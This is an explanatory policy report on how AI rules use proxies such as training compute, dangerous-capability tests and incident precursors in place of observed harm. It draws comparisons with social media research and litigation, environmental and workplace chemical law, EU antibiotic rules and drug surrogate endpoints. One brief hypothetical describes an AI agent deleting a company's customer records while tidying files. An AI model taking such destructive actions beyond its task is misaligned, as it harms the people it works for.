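# Capability measurements and leading indicators as substitutes for observed harm in AI rules

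## What does it mean to regulate on a proxy instead of on observed harm?

In AI policy, the evidence dilemma is the problem of having to write rules for a technology before anyone has strong evidence about how it affects people. The term comes from a scientific review that governments launched after a 2023 summit on AI safety and that more than 100 experts help to write. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), explains that governments that act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm that a rule could have prevented.

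Part of the difficulty is that the best AI models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Companies also hold much of the evidence. They know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep a good deal of this to themselves. The available evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images, but for risks that depend on future abilities they have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

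AI rules increasingly attach legal duties to something that can be measured before harm is observed. Regulators of social media, by contrast, waited for observed harm and then argued about it for more than a decade. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defends the earlier approach by arguing that nobody had to wait for a nuclear explosion to know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage. It counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harm. The nuclear comparison makes the case for AI rules look somewhat stronger than it is, because physicists could estimate what a bomb would do from well-tested theory, and no comparable theory connects an AI model's test score to a number of casualties. The report itself describes the science of AI evaluation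 as immature.

### Proxies and leading indicators

A proxy is a measurement that a rule uses in place of observed harm. US law, for instance, limits the lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. If a product exceeds that limit, regulators don't have to show that it poisoned a child. Lead content is a reliable proxy because toxicologists know what lead does to children.

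Lawmakers usually turn a proxy into a threshold by picking a quantity and a value, then putting heavier duties on whoever exceeds that value. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that this is crude, because risk mostly rises gradually while the duties begin all at once, and because rules built on numbers tend to favour whatever can be counted. Still, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and explain, and that it lets a company predict whether the rule will apply to it.

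A leading indicator is a proxy that should change before the harm occurs. *The 3-Tier Integrated Technology Risk Model for Occupational Safety and Health* (2026) gives workplace examples, such as the share of employees who have completed safety training or the time a firm takes to fix a known hazard. A lagging indicator, such as the injury rate, changes only after people have been hurt. Not every proxy is a leading indicator. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Audience size is a proxy for the damage a platform could do, but it grows along with whatever damage the platform is already doing, so it gives little warning.

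Some AI developers deliberately build leading indicators. Most large developers now publish a safety framework, a plan for testing their models and for what they will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that commits its developer to "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". The threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that a revised version might reach the dangerous level within a few months.

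### How companies make a model

The proxies in AI rules become available at different times because companies make a model in stages. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing power, developers feed the model an immense collection of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Finally, they build the model into a product, with filters, a chat window and perhaps access to the web, and release it.

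Developers cannot fully predict a model's abilities because those abilities come from this process, not a specification. They find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) among the most capable of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that an official definition once referred to "today's most advanced models" and that a later version dropped "today's", so that the frontier advances with the technology. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as frontier models, but newer models have long since overtaken both. A legal duty needs a more definite boundary, so each law sets its own.

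### Three measurements and their distance from harm

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers can estimate it before training because they have to budget for chips, so it is the earliest proxy available. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, adds that outsiders can verify the figure and that it correlates with both capability and risk, but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. Lawmakers have mostly chosen it because they have nothing better at that stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that regulating capabilities would be more direct. However, people often learn of a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release.

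Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. A tester might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or check whether it can correct a novice's mistakes in handling a pathogen. Final results come only after the developer has built the model and spent most of the money, but they can come before the public gets access if the developer tests in time. These evaluations are a closer proxy for harm than compute is, because they measure the ability itself. But a capability threshold mainly captures whether harm is possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that this approach often neglects the surrounding threats, which affect both how the harm would occur and how great the risk is.

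Incident precursors are near misses or minor events that share causes with a possible serious accident. Suppose an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, deletes a company's customer records while tidying up files. The company restores them from a backup and loses an afternoon, but the same mistake in a hospital without a backup could lead to deaths. Precursors mostly appear after release, though some appear during development or testing. Because they come from real users and real conditions, they are the proxy closest to actual harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations to treat them as data on the health of the whole deployment rather than as isolated anecdotes. But precursors come late. The model is usually already in use by then, and a developer that has published the weights for anyone to download cannot recall them. Another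 limitation is that incident analysis in AI safety is still nascent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

A simple formula shows what lies between each measurement and an injury. For deliberate misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

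Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, one in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that doubles the chance of success adds another $20 million. A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance of success, and only to the extent that the test resembles the real attack. It doesn't measure how many people will try or how much each success will cost. Compute is even less direct evidence, since it only hints at the ability that might raise the chance of success. An incident precursor occurs in the real world, where all three factors are already present.

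Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-related harm by a release factor, which is lower when the developer restricts access and potentially higher when anyone can download the weights. Two models with the same compute and test scores can therefore carry quite different risks.

### What a rule can demand

A measurement has no legal effect until a rule attaches a duty to it. The duties run from light to heavy:

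1. The developer discloses something: that it is training a large model, how it tests for danger, or what has gone wrong.
2. The developer tests the model, or lets outsiders test it.
3. The developer adds safeguards, for example by protecting the weights from theft, filtering dangerous requests, vetting users or monitoring what they do.
4. The developer delays the release or does not release the model at all. At the far end, it stops developing it.

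Companies' own frameworks set similar risk levels, usually as if-then commitments in which the company takes a certain measure if a model reaches a certain level. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, the chip maker NVIDIA asks its engineers to document the results for low-risk models and requires an independent committee's approval at the highest risk level. Meta allows release with suitable protections at moderate risk, forbids release at high risk and stops development at critical risk.

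Researchers disagree about which measurement should trigger which duty. Koessler and colleagues want compute to serve only as a first filter, to pick out models for scrutiny and some precautions such as better security. They leave more consequential decisions, including whether to pause, to capability tests, because compute is too far removed from risk to settle them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead ties the pause to compute, on the ground that tests cannot catch failures that nobody thought to test for. That objection to tests is fair, but it does not show that compute would pick out the right models, and getting a pause wrong would have serious consequences.

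### False positives and false negatives

A proxy can flag a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative).

Suppose companies finish 100 models in a year, and five of them could really help an amateur build a biological weapon. A rule flags every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It flags 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones, so the other 16 are false positives. The fifth dangerous model is a false negative. The rule misses it because it is small and needed little compute. Its developer trained it mainly on biological data, and it does badly on general tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that such specialised systems can be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall. The regulator could lower the compute threshold until the rule catches the fifth model, but the rule might then flag 60 models, 55 of them harmless. Moving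 the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a better proxy, or a second one alongside the first.

A rough proxy can be good enough for a light duty but indefensible for a heavy one, because false positives do more damage under a heavy duty. Sixteen false positives mean 16 unnecessary filings if the rule only requires disclosure, but 16 useful products kept off the market if it blocks release. A false negative does the same harm under either rule, and for a biological weapon that harm could be enormous.

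The example is unrealistic in one respect, since a real regulator would not know that there were five dangerous models. The regulator may discover a false negative when the model causes harm, but may never discover a false positive, because acting on a proxy tends to remove the evidence that would have shown whether the proxy was right. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards as a precaution. If no attack follows, the models may have been harmless, or they may have been dangerous and the safeguards worked.

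Any rule based on a proxy depends on whether the proxy predicts harm and whether it can withstand dispute. Once money depends on a number, companies have reason to contest how it is measured or to find ways to lower it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule can stall when the parties disagree about the measurement. They also cite an AI policy in New York as a lesson that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Compute is comparatively easy to count but predicts harm weakly, while capability tests are more closely related to the danger but much more open to dispute.

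## Why did social media regulators have no agreed early measure of harm?

In 2010, about 8% of Americans aged 12 to 17 reported in a government survey that they had had a major depressive episode in the past year. By 2021, the share was about 20%. Teenagers had taken up smartphones and social media over the same period, and many parents and politicians suspected a connection. Regulators had possible proxies for harm, such as the number of young users or the hours they spent online, but researchers never agreed that either predicted harm. Social media became part of nearly every teenager's life while researchers were still debating the question.

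### What the studies found

The cheapest studies ask large numbers of teenagers how much they use screens and how they feel, but the results can depend on which survey questions a researcher picks. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two psychologists then at Oxford, addressed this with a specification curve analysis, running many defensible versions of the analysis and looking at the full range of results. Their 355,358 adolescents came from two American surveys and a British one, which the Oxford Internet Institute dates to between 2007 and 2016. Teenagers who used more digital technology reported lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation, a correlation of about -0.06, where 0 means no relation and -1 a perfect negative one. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being. In *Improving Transparency*, a doctoral thesis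 chapter covering the same analysis, Orben judged the effects "probably too small to warrant policy change".

A correlation can't show whether screens make teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turn to screens. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) addressed this problem by combining the dates when Facebook opened to different American colleges, starting in 2004, with a long-running survey of students' health. Suppose Facebook reaches college A a year before college B. If depression rises by three percentage points at A over that year and by one point at B, the estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, two points. This assumes that depression would otherwise have followed the same trend at both colleges. That assumption needs checking because Facebook began at Harvard and reached selective colleges early.

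Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. In a line of 100 students ordered from best to worst mental health, that would move the middle student about three places towards the worse end. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, gives the results as a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in generalised anxiety disorder. But the study concerns college students, and Facebook was then a very different product. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that it had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing.

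Deactivation experiments come closer to a drug trial. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who left gained about an hour a day and reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than a comparison group. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) describes a larger experiment, with roughly 35,000 users, in which people left for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Both experiments recruited adults. Participants knew whether they had quit, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

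The newest research hasn't brought the two sides much closer. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues had more than 120 researchers evaluate 26 claims about phones, social media and adolescents. Nearly all agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries, but they called the evidence on remedies such as age limits preliminary. In January 2026 Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reported on a study that followed about 25,000 pupils over three school years, from age 11 to 14. Pupils who increased their use of social media did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression the following year.

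### Haidt's reading and Odgers's reply

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case for serious harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Haidt argues that childhood moved from play to phones between about 2010 and 2015, and that this deprived children of sleep, attention and time with friends. He says the large surveys obscure the harm because their results combine girls with boys, and Instagram with television. When Haidt, Jean Twenge and colleagues reanalysed the survey data in 2022 for girls and social media alone, they found that social media use was more strongly linked to poor mental health than binge drinking was. Haidt also thinks experiments on individuals miss part of the harm, since a girl who quits alone is cut off from friends who are still on the app.

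Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had mostly found no effects or small, mixed ones. Odgers warned that causation may run the other way, with troubled teenagers spending more time online, and pointed to other possible causes of distress in the United States, including economic hardship and exposure to violence.

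The college study is evidence against reverse causation as the whole explanation, because the timing of Facebook's arrival on each campus did not depend on students' moods. But it only partly supports Haidt's argument. A 9% increase in depression is tiny next to a rise from 8% to 20%, so later apps would need to have done far more damage than early Facebook, which is possible but can't be shown by this study.

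Haidt and Odgers also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Haidt thinks limiting phones would do little harm even if he is wrong about the cause. Odgers worries that governments will address the wrong cause while troubled teenagers go without help. This is another instance of the evidence dilemma, and a better estimate of the average effect would not necessarily resolve it.

### Why more data did not end the dispute

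A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users, and heavy use lowers well-being by a full standard deviation in one in 20 of them but doesn't affect the rest. The average heavy user is then only 0.05 standard deviations worse off, and heavy use explains less than 0.1% of the variation in well-being, well under Orben and Przybylski's ceiling. Yet in a country with 10 million heavy users, half a million teenagers would be severely harmed.

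Some evidence suggests that effects differ from person to person. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Ine Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day. After passively browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the rest felt no different. That 10% is about six teenagers, so the study is better evidence that responses vary than of how many people are at risk.

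Most of the surveys also relied on teenagers to estimate their own screen time, which people do badly. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared such estimates with device logs and found a correlation of only 0.38. Random errors would weaken the measured relationship between screen time and well-being, so that a true correlation of -0.16 would appear as about -0.06. But if depressed teenagers tend to overestimate their screen time, the link would look too strong. *Discussion*, the closing chapter of Orben's thesis, reports that different measures of technology use agreed poorly with one another, and that the retrospective questionnaires common in the field gave the most negative correlations with well-being. Researchers could therefore disagree about harm partly because they were measuring different things.

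The platforms had much better records. They logged what each user saw and for how long, and they could run experiments that no university could afford. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether the emotions in posts were contagious, and found a very small effect. Outsiders could study such data only if a company agreed.

### How US courts turned the dispute into a legal barrier

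In the United States the scientific dispute became a legal one, because a law that restricts what minors can see or post online may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Because the ban depended on a game's content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech is necessary to solve it.

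Defending its law on violent video games, California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm. It argued that the legislature could instead make a predictive judgement from competing studies, which is roughly what lawmakers do when they choose a proxy. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the studies showed only correlations, and one of the state's main experts had conceded that the effects were about the same size as those of violence on television. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law should be struck down but objected to the Court's reasoning. He wrote that the implications of a new technology may become apparent only with time, and that legislators may be better placed than judges to assess them.

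NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, has since relied on *Brown* to challenge state laws that require age checks or parental consent for social media. *Courts Enjoin Internet Censorship Laws in Louisana and Arkansas* quotes a 2025 ruling against Louisiana, which held that the state had "not established a causal relationship" between social media use and harm to minors' health. Proof of harm would not have been enough to save the law, because the judge also thought it covered both too much and too little. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Arkansas accepted that unfettered access to social media harms minors but still permanently blocked the Arkansas law because it was not narrowly tailored to that harm.

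Ohio had more success in June 2026, when the Sixth Circuit upheld a law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account (*NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, 2026). Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and conceded that much of the evidence showed only correlation. He considered it enough that the US Surgeon General and other researchers had found a "potentially significant connection" with depression and distorted body image. Calvert (2026) objects in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that this abandons *Brown*'s requirement of a direct causal link. The objection has force, and Clay's reasoning also has limited weight as precedent because neither of the other judges joined it. Judge Alice Batchelder sided with Ohio because she found that NetChoice had not met its burden in challenging the whole law. Judge Kevin Ritz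 did not doubt that social media can harm minors but would have struck the law down, partly because a child can use the site without further supervision once a parent has consented.

Two more states, Georgia and Florida, won in October 2026, again without having to prove causation. According to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), Georgia won because NetChoice had not given the judges enough information about everything the law covered. Florida may now enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14, and the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered the law likely content-neutral. Content-neutral laws face a lower standard of review, under which the Supreme Court had earlier given weight to a legislature's predictions. A state's chances may therefore depend more on how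 it drafts the law than on the quality of its evidence.

In the Ohio case, both sides agreed to call no expert witnesses and to skip discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each party can demand the other's documents. The judges therefore had to assess the harm largely from published material, without the companies' own research.

### What the companies could see

Some of that research had already leaked. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and the US authorities. In one slide from 2019, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and it relied on their own view of the cause. Facebook replied that some of the studies were very small, and that for 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls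 who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

In 2023, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told the US Senate about an internal survey that was closer to a leading indicator. In that 2021 survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the past week. A company that repeats such a survey can see a problem growing long before it appears in police records or hospital statistics, and can check within weeks whether a new safety feature has helped.

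Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs accuse the company of burying evidence of harm, while Meta maintains that the method was flawed because participants already expected Facebook to be bad for them. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the academic deactivation experiments. But outside researchers could have tried to correct for participants' expectations if they had known about the study.

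More such material came out in trials in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The damages came to $6 million (Grasso, *What to know about Meta trial over youth mental health*, 2026). The plaintiff's case rested on design features such as infinite scroll, not on other people's posts. Meta has appealed. In August, a New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

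Later that month, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland and accused it of hiding its research. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) mentions an internal document that described teenagers as "hooked". Eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. The terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states. In October, Meta also settled with a teenager midway through a trial over claims that social media caused depression and eating disorders, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing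 Claims Social Media Caused Depression, Eating Disorders* (2026).

None of this amounts to scientific agreement. A settlement ends a case without a finding on cause, and the Los Angeles verdict concerns one person, under a civil standard that requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Still, regulators could have had leading indicators, because Meta had several. They were imperfect, and some of them recorded harm already happening to individual teenagers, but they would have given a regulator years of warning about the wider problem. Regulators lacked a way to see the numbers, check how the company had produced them and compare them across platforms. In the EU, approved researchers can now request some platform data under the Digital Services Act.

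### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers also keep much of their evidence private, and because a worrying test result can later be used against them in a lawsuit, they have a reason not to test too thoroughly. The resemblance to social media is closest for harms that build up through use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. No test before release can show how millions of teenagers will feel after three years of confiding in one. Researchers would again have to look for serious harm to a few people that a small average effect can hide.

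The comparison with social media mostly fails for dangerous capabilities, because testers can check for them before a model's release. They don't need a control group of teenagers or a decade of survey data, and another team with access to the model can repeat the test. Nobody could have tested the Facebook of 2004 this way, because whatever harm social media did came from years of use by a whole generation and from features the companies added over that time.

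A capability test doesn't solve one problem from *Brown*. California knew exactly what was in the games but could not show what happened to the children who played them. Likewise, a tester who knows what a model can do still doesn't know how much harm will follow.

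## How have other regulators acted on predicted harm, and when did their proxies fail?

California needed strong proof in *Brown* because its law restricted speech. American courts require less proof for restrictions on chemicals. A federal agency can limit a fuel additive or a solvent before anyone has proved that it hurt people, although judges have disagreed about how much the agency must show first. European judges have faced the same problem with antibiotics. These cases mostly concern when a regulator may rely on a prediction. Medicine offers better evidence on whether such predictions come true, because researchers have tested some medical proxies against deaths.

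### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in 1923 to make engines run better, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained them. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses, and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. It was much harder to prove that lead from exhausts made people ill, because people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Everyone breathed the same polluted air, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They also expected the damage to come from a lifetime of low exposure, but cars had emitted lead at that rate for 20 years at most.

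The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in gasoline in stages to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them, but the full court upheld the EPA's order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

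Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. In his view, danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can justify a rule, as can a larger chance of milder harm. Wright also rejected Ethyl's argument that the harm should at least be probable. The agency could draw conclusions from incomplete data and from relationships that scientists suspected but had not confirmed, though it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

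The EPA's proxy was the amount of lead in people's blood. Health officials treated 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood as unmistakable poisoning. The agency chose 40 as the level to prevent, though it acknowledged that 40 was not a sharp line between health and disease. It then calculated how much lead in the air would bring someone with an average diet up to 40, and found that the air in parts of some large cities already contained that much. In two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet, volunteers absorbed about as much lead from the air as the EPA's calculation predicted.

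Wright acknowledged that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, because the judges only asked whether the agency's decision had a rational basis. Later research supported the agency's proxy but not its threshold of 40 micrograms, which missed a great deal of harm. US health authorities now follow up children at about 3.5 micrograms.

Wright also contrasted this power with another part of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA sets national air standards that every state must meet by a deadline. He read that part as requiring proof of actual harm before the process could start. Congress had apparently wanted stronger evidence for the more disruptive intervention.

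### Benzene at work

The US Supreme Court was stricter four years later in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

The evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million or less was thin. A study by Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, but all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals. Government researchers had earlier reported extra leukaemia deaths at two factories where they believed exposures had mostly been below 15 parts per million. For one factory, they relied on a 1946 report that the air was within safe limits, but they later admitted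 that the safe limit in 1946 was 100 parts per million.

OSHA instead based the new limit on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. It assumed that no level was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, and it set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that this reversed the burden of proof. OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk, though Stevens denied that it would have to wait for workers to die. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be.

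An industry witness had estimated for OSHA that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA rejected the estimate because it thought the data were too poor for any such calculation. It might have done better to produce and defend a rough number of its own. The agency later did so and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, but the old limit had stayed in force for another seven years.

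The two cases are more alike than they may seem. They interpret different laws, and in both the agency needed to show a "significant" risk but didn't need proof of harm. The difference between them matters most when a harm would be severe but probably won't happen. Suppose scientists think there is a 30% chance that a chemical kills one exposed worker in 100 over a career, and a 70% chance that it is harmless. The overall risk to each worker is three in 1,000, which is three times the risk in Stevens's example. Wright's approach would let the agency act on that risk. Under Stevens's test the agency might lose because the chemical is probably harmless, although a judge could also treat the three in 1,000 as the risk that counts. Many predictions about AI misuse also involve a less-than-even chance of very serious harm.

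OSHA's rule also included a lighter requirement. Where the air contained more than 0.5 parts per million, employers had to keep measuring it and offer workers a medical examination twice a year. Nobody challenged this requirement in court, even though the evidence of harm at that level was even weaker.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

The precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act before scientists have established how real or serious a risk is. In December 1998, the EU's member governments, acting through the Council, banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to people and that related medicines would stop working in hospitals. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, although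 Danish doctors did not yet use the related medicines. The Council imposed its ban even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought Denmark's data did not justify one.

Pfizer challenged the ban and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), but the ruling limited precautionary action. As Segnana (2002) discusses in *The Precautionary Principle*, authorities cannot act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" and must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as they can. They may then depart from their experts' advice, because politicians are responsible for deciding how much risk society should accept, but they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds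 that authorities cannot aim for zero risk. The US Supreme Court had objected to a similar aim in OSHA's cancer policy.

The judges applied these limits leniently. Denmark had submitted a new experiment on live rats as evidence that resistance could spread, and the scientific committee replied briefly that the experiment contained no new information. The judges decided that this reply was not a proper scientific opinion and let the Council rely on the experiment. The Council had not asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, so the judges accepted what scientists knew about similar antibiotics instead.

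Pfizer's case suggests that an authority with some experimental evidence and a reasoned explanation can fairly easily satisfy the rule against acting on hypothetical risks. Part of the justification for the ban was that antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to reverse. If the governments had waited for patients to fall ill with untreatable infections, a ban would have come too late to make the medicines effective again.

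### Surrogate endpoints in drug approval

Drug regulators have for decades used proxies called surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that replace the outcome patients care about, such as survival, in a trial. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes and heart attacks. A drug may lower blood pressure within weeks, while a trial that counts strokes can take years and need thousands of patients. These proxies usually represent a benefit, so a false result can lead regulators to approve a useless or harmful drug.

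The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant ordinary approval based on a surrogate with a strong record. For serious conditions, it can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. The company then normally has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. *Challenges and opportunities for designing clinical trials for antibody mediated rejection* gives an example from organ transplantation, where a drug could first win approval based on an early measure, but full approval would require evidence that it improves an outcome such as the survival of the transplanted organ.

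If the benefit does not appear, the FDA can withdraw the drug, but this may take a long time. In 2011, the agency gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the FDA withdrew approval in 2023.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. For deaths, this second requirement can be written as

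risk of death, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of death, given the surrogate alone.

The condition means that once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, knowing which drug the patient took adds nothing to the prediction of survival. It fails if the drug also affects survival in some other way, for instance by damaging the liver. Most drugs have some side effects, so *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reasonably calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. The standard is still useful for showing what can go wrong.

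A surrogate that predicts very well which patients will die can still be a poor guide to which treatments will save them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually predict outcomes for individual patients but less often predict the effects of treatments. One reason is that a third factor, such as disease severity, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, in which case changing the surrogate would not change the disease.

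### How the CAST trial exposed a bad proxy

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed suppressing the beats would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that belief. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the proxy had already improved for everyone in the trial. Patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. In the encainide comparison, 432 patients received the drug and 425 a placebo. In the flecainide comparison, 323 received the drug and 318 a placebo.

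The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the deaths by cause after an average of 10 months, and NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
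| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Prentice's condition failed because the drugs improved the surrogate but raised the risk of death in some other way, which the investigators still did not understand when they published these results in 1991.

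Doctors were unlikely to notice this in their own patients. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor would have seen fewer extra beats and no new symptoms. When a patient died suddenly, the original heart disease was an obvious explanation, and a comparison group was needed to show that the drugs were responsible.

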